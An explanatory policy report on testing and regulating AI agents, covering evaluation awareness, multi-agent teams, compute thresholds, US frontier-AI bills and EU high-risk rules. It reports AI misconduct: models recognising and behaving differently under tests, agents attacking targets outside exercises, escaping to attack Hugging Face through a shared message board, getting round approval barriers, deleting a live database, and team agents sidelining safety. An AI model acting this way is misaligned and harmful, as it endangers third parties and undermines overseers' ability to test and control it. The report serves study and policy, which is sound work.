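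Models can often recognise a test from its format. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning cited cues such as exam-style questions and requests to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It was much less likely to label simulations built from real conversations as tests, so developers can reduce this problem by using realistic material.

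Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested is not enough to measure how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from AISI for two versions of Claude. Asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who counted only those remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

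It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes results from Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception. Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. OpenAI's own comparison is more reassuring, because Astra drew about half as many serious warnings in simulated coding work as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference remained when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, although the remaining tasks could still include some where a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

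Mistaking the real world for a test can be more dangerous than the opposite mistake. During the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections and partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Developers therefore have reason not to dismiss harm that an agent does in a test, even if it correctly recognised the simulation, because an agent willing to attack simulated targets could attack real ones that it mistakes for simulated.

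A test can still be informative when the agent suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by artificial surroundings from suspicion caused by the task itself. An agent asked to do something with very high stakes might suspect a test wherever it was working. If it would be equally suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide to how it would behave there.

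### Agents change one another's behaviour

Even a realistic test of one agent may not predict what several will do together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

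With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so the results do not show that teams generally become riskier as models improve. A developer could not have predicted the team's behaviour from a test of the single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

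As happens in human organisations, each agent kept to its own part of the program, so the team was less likely to check whether the finished software was safe. Agents that noticed a problem were more likely to ignore it or treat it as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams behaved much more like single agents when one member was responsible for overall safety and the manager first wrote down the safety requirements. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

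In an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) based ten consulting tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had punished, such as discriminatory lending. When some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and finished it without them. The rate at which a model refuses when working alone would therefore overstate how likely a team is to refuse. Both studies used tasks in which business and safety goals conflict, so they show that teams can behave worse than their members, but not how often this happens in everyday work.

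These teams were also supposed to cooperate, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A test of planned teamwork would probably have missed those agents' message board. OpenAI has since built a test around a fake message board with posts instructing agents to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But OpenAI acknowledges that its tests do not yet measure communication between agents working for the same user in its coding software, although it has already noticed such communication internally.

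### What developers can forecast

An agent's average skill is easier to predict than its rare dangerous actions because every run adds information about skill. If an agent completes 300 of 500 test tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind is probably within about four percentage points of 60%. If the same 500 runs contain no dangerous action, the developer has shown only that such actions occur in less than about 0.6% of runs, which would allow up to about 6,000 in a million runs.

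Common failures are fairly predictable too. Across 60 comparisons, Williams and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. Their simulation would also have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents tend to choose similar types of action each time they attempt a task, but in a varying order. The order can matter a great deal, since an agent that backs up a database and then deletes a table does far less damage than one that deletes the table first.

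The effect of removing a permission, such as the power to delete records, is the most predictable because it depends least on what the agent decides to do. The effect of instructions is less predictable. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. At the lower rate, a million runs would still produce about 4,000 attacks.

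Requiring approval falls in between. In OpenAI's tests of office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases. This fell to 8.0% when OpenAI gave the model a policy on when to stop and ask the user, but the policy depended on the model following it. Software that refuses to make a payment until a person approves it would be more dependable, as long as the agent had no other way to pay. A skilled agent might find a way round, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But engineers can inspect a barrier for holes before the agent runs, whereas they can't inspect the agent's future decisions.

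### Are newer models more reliable?

The comparison between Astra and Sol is the best evidence that they are. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Astra drew 34 serious warnings and Sol drew 73. A warning counted as serious if it was for an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI also took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and planted an unauthorised shortcut in each. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

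Astra took none of the shortcuts, but OpenAI warns that this does not show it would respect every limit in real settings. The model also attacked outside targets in 12% of AISI's runs when nobody had mentioned the internet. The rate of serious warnings fell, but only to about one in 1,600 tasks, and warnings for searching for credentials became more frequent. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour than its predecessor's, which makes it harder for the company to check whether the improvement is genuine.

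Other evidence is mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, published in February 2026, before Astra and Mythos 5, found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy improved faster. Larger models were often less consistent from one run to the next. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview on tests of its behaviour, but better than most other Claude models. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

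Newer models probably show fewer of the failures that developers already know about, because developers train and test against those. Lawmakers have much less reason to rely on improvement in situations nobody has tested.

### A skill level, a use or a list of acts

A capability rule depends on an agent's skill level, which is what tests measure best. Conduct is harder to predict from skill. Astra is better at cyberattacks than Sol but drew fewer serious warnings, so a regulator who ranked the two by skill would have put them in the wrong order for that kind of misbehaviour. Skill is a better guide to how much damage an agent could do if it misbehaved.

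Applying a deployment-context rule requires knowing what the agent will be used for. In the newsroom, everyone knew that Claudius was there to sell snacks. From that, they could predict that the losses would be small, but not that customers would forge documents to get free snacks.

Regulators can write a behaviour rule without knowing how often an agent will fail. A requirement to get approval before deleting records works the same way whether the agent would wrongly delete them once in a hundred runs or once in a million. But regulators do have to list the acts the rule covers, and they may miss some. Claudius, the agent running a vending machine in Anthropic's office, was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Hardly anyone writing rules for a vending machine would have thought to list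 onion futures. A requirement to get approval for any contract would have covered them, but a person would then also have had to approve the routine contracts.

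## Should the law limit what models are capable of?

Most capability rules that legislatures have passed so far place duties on developers of advanced models without capping capability. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let developers train models as skilled as they like, but require them to do things such as test a model or publish their safety plans once the model is advanced enough. Bills in the US Congress, none of which is law, go further. Several would let the government block a dangerous model, and one would ban systems that surpass human abilities.

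### From a number to a duty

Legislators writing a capability rule choose a trigger, decide who measures it and attach duties to the result. The most common trigger is a compute threshold, partly because a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts. The estimate uses the number of parameters, N (the adjustable values inside the model), and the number of tokens in the training data, D (words or word fragments). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it, so the total is about 6 × N × D operations.

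For example, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's 10^26, so the model can trigger duties in the EU but not in California.

A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, although the developer can try to show otherwise. The developer must test the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

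The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, they define tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. They then test the model and go ahead only if the risk is within that limit.

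Under this system, computing power determines which developers have to test their models, and the test results determine what happens next. Each developer still chooses the acceptable level of risk, so two companies could get the same results and make different decisions.

### Computing power, money or tested skill

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act, which New York amended in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, follows the same pattern. Both laws also require developers to report certain incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

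A revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups from paperwork, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill circulated in June 2026, used revenue of more than $500 million to decide which developers needed a safety framework, ArcaMax reported. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, points out that a well-funded laboratory with no sales could have trained advanced models without any duties under that draft.

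The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that grew out of the draft, mostly closes this gap. Its basic duties apply to anyone who crosses the compute threshold. Its heavier duties, which include audits, apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion and sold nothing would still avoid the audits.

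| Law or bill | Computing power used in training | Money | Heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework |
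| FRONTIER Act (July), large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act (July), very large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

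A test of a model's skill is the most direct trigger for legal duties, because it measures the ability lawmakers are worried about. For example, the duties could apply to any model that turned more than a certain share of software flaws into working attacks. But a model usually scores higher with more attempts, more time and better tools, so the law would have to specify all of these. Developers would also know which test the law used, and could train their models to do well or badly on it.

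Another drawback of skill thresholds is that nobody can test a model's skill until the model exists. By then its developer may already be using it internally, and someone could steal it. The computing power used to train a model is a worse measure of danger, but the developer knows it in advance. Lawmakers therefore tend to use computing power to identify the models worth testing and leave skill thresholds to the developers' own frameworks.

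### A ceiling on agency

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators measure and limit agency separately from intelligence. The two can differ, since a less skilled model may keep going for days where a more skilled one gives up at the first obstacle. Boddy and Joseph divide agency into preference rigidity (how firmly a system sticks to its preferences), independent operation (how far it works without people) and goal persistence (how long it pursues a goal).

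Boddy and Joseph would measure these traits with representation engineering, which looks at a model's internal activity rather than its answers. To measure persistence, researchers could give the model pairs of prompts, one that makes it act persistently and one that doesn't, and find the pattern of internal activity that best separates the two. The strength of that pattern during a real task would be the model's score. Researchers can also weaken the pattern, which might make the model less persistent. Boddy and Joseph suggest that regulators could use such scores to require tests, set limits for particular fields, and impose a ceiling on agency to prevent harm to society as a whole.

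The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to this idea. Most of the agents involved ran on the research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and many had impossible tasks. A less persistent model with the same hacking skill might have given up.

But customers also pay for persistence, since an agent that stops whenever a test fails is bad at programming. A company could get round a ceiling on agency by having the harness restart the model whenever it stopped. A regulator could enforce one limit for all models only if the scores meant the same thing across different internal designs. For now, the ceiling is a research proposal and is far from ready for a legislature to adopt.

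### The FRONTIER Act, in July and in November

Three bills in Congress would regulate frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

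Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. In a press release from Obernolte's office, the Republican Erin Houchin said the escape was exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't be kept private.

Under the July bill, large developers would hire auditors to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, stresses this difference. A company could pass the audit by following a weak framework, but the verifier could still find its precautions inadequate.

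Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with certain weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Computing power determines which developers have duties under the bill, but the danger they have to prevent is defined partly by the model's conduct.

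Under the proposal described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

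These powers might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face cut them off, so the Secretary would have had no reason to act in time. The Secretary would also have needed to find a risk of far greater harm than the attack caused. A verifier working inside OpenAI from the spring might have done more by asking about the message board that staff had noticed.

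*Congress moves at tech pace* also faults the bill because only the verifiers would have a duty to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, and they would cover only about five companies. The bill would give the regulator no budget and let the Secretary dismiss its head at will. Another critique makes the same point in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

The July bill's supporters included Fathom, which promotes independent verifiers, and the Alliance for a Better Future. Their endorsements appear on Capitol Releases. Most of the controversy was over the bill's effect on state laws. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents, and Trahan's office named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its targets. The bill's sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of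 state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The June draft had gone further in overriding state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful overall because of its effect on state laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also opposed the draft's provisions on state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour.

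Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. The new version would leave stronger state laws in place but still has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

### Approval before release, and inspectors inside the companies

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could release the model unless the government stepped in. Hashim and colleagues consider the licensing approach close to what the Trump administration already does in practice. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organisations for testing.

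Requiring approval gives developers a reason to produce evidence, because they can't bring a model to market until they do. But a slow regulator can also delay a harmless product. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the strength of a check before release is limited by how well CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, can keep up with new models. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

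The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the bill in November, followed by a discussion draft. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

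The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could require meaningful human oversight of model development, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The aim is to control the pace at which AI systems help build their own successors. Inputs such as computing power would be easier to limit than capabilities, because a developer could dispute how much more capable one model is than another.

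Support for some control over the pace of AI extends beyond the bill's sponsors. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The statement doesn't propose a particular limit, so signing it is not the same as endorsing the SAFE AI Act. Rep. Whitesides's office cites the statement in support of a milder bill, which would have CAISI track AI self-improvement without limiting it.

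Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, although only the MONITOR Act would require approval for every release of an advanced model. They regard delay as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

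In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor that states could build on, and Maloy welcomes outside checks on companies' work. People who prefer independent verifiers could object that government safety standards would fall behind AI unless CAISI updated them often. When Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, endorsed the July FRONTIER Act, he said that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work because AI moves faster than the law.

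Other proposals would combine federal powers with limits on the states. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Anthropic has circulated a separate draft. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

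### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest proposal is Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill to ban systems that surpass human cognition and performance. Unlike the other bills, which address whether a particular model is safe enough, it would ban a level of capability in itself. Outside Congress, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a Future of Life Institute statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

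A regulator would struggle to tell when a system had become capable enough to be banned. AI systems already outperform most people at some tasks and make mistakes on others that a child would avoid. A ban on systems that are better than people at a few tasks would cover products that millions of people use, but if the ban required a system to be better at everything, the system could be extremely dangerous for years before the ban applied. This difficulty is part of Tsipursky's case for regulating permissions instead.

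A ban on building such systems also has to apply before anyone can test them. Regulators could therefore cap training computation or require developers to pause and test during training. Either would make the ban easier to enforce, but the ban would then depend on the same imperfect measures as the milder rules, and getting them wrong would have much more serious consequences.

### Why regulate skill at all?

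The best reason for the law to limit a model's capabilities is that this limits the damage an agent can do, however it behaves. Suppose an agent goes wrong in a fraction p of its runs, and D is the most damage it could do in one run. The average damage per run is then at most p × D. Tests before release estimate p poorly when it is small, but a reliable limit on D would still hold if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

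The intrusion at Hugging Face took considerable skill. Weaker agents with the same instructions and impossible tasks might have tried just as hard to get information about the scorer, but would probably have failed.

However, an agent's level of skill limits only the harm that takes skill to cause. Replit's agent needed very little skill to delete a live database because it already had access. D also depends on how many agents work together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled their findings, so testing one agent alone could have underestimated what the group could do.

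The other main argument is that model developers are easier to supervise than the businesses that use agents. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but almost any company can use an agent. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the July FRONTIER Act's top tier would include roughly five developers. A regulator could have a team of specialists at each of them, but not at every business that uses an agent. If the specialists found a problem in a model, the developer could fix it once, before thousands of businesses built on the model.

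This argument is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop distributing such a model, but could not recall the copies already on other people's computers. Regulators would have to intervene before the weights were published, and a developer outside their jurisdiction might not cooperate.

### Is computing power too crude a measure?

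The amount of computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in skill because of their data and training methods. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which passes on much of the larger model's skill for a fraction of the computation. A threshold based on training compute also does not count the computing power that people use after training, when an agent may improve its results by working for longer or making more attempts.

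Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that computing power is easy to measure, and hard to hide because a large training run needs an enormous number of chips. They can add that a threshold only selects models for closer examination, which can correct many of the threshold's errors. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

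That reply is convincing when the duty is light. If the filter wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to write some reports. Under a ban, the same mistake would mean that the developer lost its product and the public lost any benefit from it, so measuring skill directly matters more as the rule gets stricter.

### Weak models with strong permissions

A model with modest capabilities can do serious harm if someone gives it a password with broad access. Capability rules would do little about a case like Replit's, because people could have built a similar agent on a model far below any proposed threshold.

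Some capability rules do take tools into account. The European Commission can consider a model's access to tools and its level of autonomy when deciding whether to designate it. The July FRONTIER Act would require a new report when a developer substantially changes how it deploys a model, for example by adding a feature that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. Neither would cover an ordinary company that connects an existing model to its payroll system.

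Advocates of capability rules can accept this and still defend the rules. A weak model with strong permissions mostly endangers the company that granted them, which can revoke them, but a highly skilled model may be able to get into systems belonging to people who never agreed to use it. Capability rules could cover models able to do damage far beyond the systems they are connected to, and other laws could cover the payroll agent.

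### Attackers and defenders need the same skills

Finding a vulnerability in a computer system is the first step in both fixing it and exploiting it, so a cap on this skill would weaken defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face ran into a similar problem when the filters on commercial models hampered its investigation and its staff had to switch to GLM-5.2. If US law had capped the hacking skill of American companies' models, attackers could still have used foreign ones, and defenders would have had fewer good models to choose from.

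A law could instead control who gets access to the skill. A developer could give a powerful model to security teams first, to let them repair their systems before others get it. This would help most with flaws that engineers can fix quickly, and less with hospital equipment or power stations, where repairs may take years.

The FRONTIER Act's test of whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk would let a verifier count defensive uses in a model's favour. But it would let a developer justify a very dangerous model by predicting very large benefits. The developer would know more than the verifier about both the benefits and the risks, and would have a financial interest in the result. A fixed safety standard, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be harder for developers to dispute, but could keep a useful model from people who needed it.

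### Thresholds go out of date

Better training methods let developers reach the same skill with less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, a developer could match a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP by using about 5 × 10^25 a year later, below the American threshold. After about three and a third years, the amount needed would be about 10^25 and could fall below the European threshold too. The newest models would probably still be covered, because developers keep using more computation, but models that reach the same dangerous skills with less computation would not be.

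The July FRONTIER Act handles this badly. It directs the regulator to consider more efficient training methods when reviewing the threshold, but allows it only to raise the threshold, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower it. There is a case for raising it if computing becomes so cheap that harmless models cross it, but a sensible law would allow changes in both directions. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends letting the regulator lower the threshold.

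The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold in response to technical progress. In California, a state agency has to recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Frequent changes also make it harder for developers to know which duties will apply to a training run, which they may plan many months ahead.

How much it helps to delay a dangerous capability depends on whether defences improve in the meantime. A model that can find a certain type of software flaw is less dangerous once engineers have fixed most of those flaws. Knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon could stay dangerous for much longer. Regulators who rely on a single compute threshold treat both risks the same. If they tested models for particular skills, they could relax one limit and keep the other.

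### Tests can cause the harm they measure

The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026 all happened during cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off. A law that required more tests of this kind could therefore cause more incidents.

Moving the work to government would not remove the danger, since AISI is itself a government body. Its quick response to an alert does suggest that good security monitoring can limit the damage. The SAFE AI Act would add government tests to the developers' own, so more people would handle models without their usual safeguards.

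Not testing is dangerous too, since the first people to discover what a model can do might be its customers or people who have stolen it. Lawmakers could require testers to cut off internet access, watch agents continuously and give someone on duty the authority to stop a run. They could also allow milder tests, such as asking a model to explain an attack instead of carrying it out. These would be safer but less informative, because a model that can describe an attack may be unable to complete one, and an agent may succeed by trying methods it would never have mentioned.

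## Should the law depend on where agents are deployed?

The EU AI Act has the most developed rules on deployment contexts, which depend on what an agent is used for rather than how capable its model is. The maker of an agent that sorts holiday photos has almost no duties under the Act, while the maker of one that sorts asylum applications has many, even if both agents run on the same model. This suits people who want the law to leave most uses of AI alone. But the maker has to state the agent's purpose before selling it, and an agent can do many things that its maker never described.

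### How the EU sorts AI systems

An AI system can become "high-risk" under the Act in two ways. One applies to regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require an outside safety assessment. The other is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising emotions
- critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply
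- education, such as deciding who gets a university place
- employment, such as recruitment, promotion and dismissal
- essential services, such as public benefits, personal credit scores and emergency calls
- law enforcement, such as judging how reliable evidence is
- migration and border control, such as examining asylum claims
- justice and democratic processes, such as assisting judges

Only the uses on the list count as high-risk. For example, a system that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that scores a company's is not.

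Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Regulators determine this purpose from the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider classifies the system before selling it, and national authorities can check the classification.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these definitions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the draft, a provider can't take a system off the list just by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. A provider can claim an exemption if the system only does a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a human assessment, improves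 work a person has already finished, or checks past decisions for patterns. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, can never be exempt.

### The duties, and their delay

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, and document how the system works. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight, and have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must have it assessed against these requirements. In every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider does this assessment itself. Once the system is on sale, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents.

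Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, have trained people oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell people when they use the system to make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

None of these duties applies yet. The Annex III duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

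The main reason was a lack of technical standards, which define for engineers what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" requires in practice. Companies that follow the official standards can presume they comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Many member states were also late setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

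It is reasonable to delay a duty that companies don't yet know how to meet, but employers are already using agents. Data protection and equality law still apply to these employers. An employer whose agent rejected every applicant over 50 could face a claim for age discrimination, but no law would have required anyone to test the agent for this beforehand.

Some systems will escape the duties for longer. A provider that sells one unit of a system before the duties begin can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. A firm could release a recruitment agent in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk requirements for years. But makers of agents often replace the model inside, which could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

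### An agent sold to screen job applicants

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that reads job applications, scores each candidate and gives recruiters a shortlist. The European Commission uses almost the same example in its draft. The system is high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because they rely mainly on its scores.

Once the duties apply, the software firm, as the provider, will have to check for problems such as the agent giving women or disabled applicants lower scores, and design the agent so that a recruiter can understand and overrule it. The employer, as the deployer, will have to put a trained person in charge of the agent, tell applicants about it, and stop using it and alert the firm if it appears dangerous.

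Small differences in the task can change whether an agent is exempt. An agent that only schedules interviews is exempt, as is one that files CVs in a searchable database. A tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a person chooses the required qualifications, but not if the AI chooses them. An applicant's own agent, which tailors a CV to the vacancy, falls outside the employment rules altogether.

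These distinctions work well for software that does the same thing every time, but an agent chooses its own steps. If a recruiter asks it to file 300 applications, it might rank them from strongest to weakest, and the recruiter might read only the first 20. The agent has then in effect drawn up a shortlist, although the provider sold a filing tool.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a ranking system into several agents that each do something harmless, because linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. This makes deliberate evasion harder, but it doesn't help with a filing agent that starts ranking candidates without anyone planning it.

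### A general office agent asked to do the same job

Now suppose the employer has no recruitment software but pays for a general office agent that handles email, documents and spreadsheets. A manager asks it to rank 200 applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the legal position depends largely on how the maker has described the agent.

| How the maker presents the agent | Is the agent high-risk? | Who has the provider's duties? |
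|---|---|---|
| Suitable for all kinds of office work, with no clear limits | Yes, particularly if uses such as recruitment are feasible and foreseeable | The maker |
| The terms of service exclude recruitment, but the advertising shows the agent ranking candidates | Yes | The maker |
| All the materials clearly and consistently exclude recruitment | Not as sold, but it becomes high-risk if the employer changes its purpose to recruitment | The employer |

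In the last case, the manager's request could turn the employer into a provider, because anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The employer would then have to test and document an agent it did not build. The original maker must normally help by sharing technical documents, explaining known failures and giving access for testing, but not if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a maker whose customer ignored its instructions, but it leaves the employer with duties it probably can't carry out.

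It is unclear whether a single request is enough to change an agent's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a deployer becomes a provider. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user, rather than the provider, defines the intended purpose of a general-purpose tool, because the user decides what to do with it. This reading would protect makers but is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the use the provider intends.

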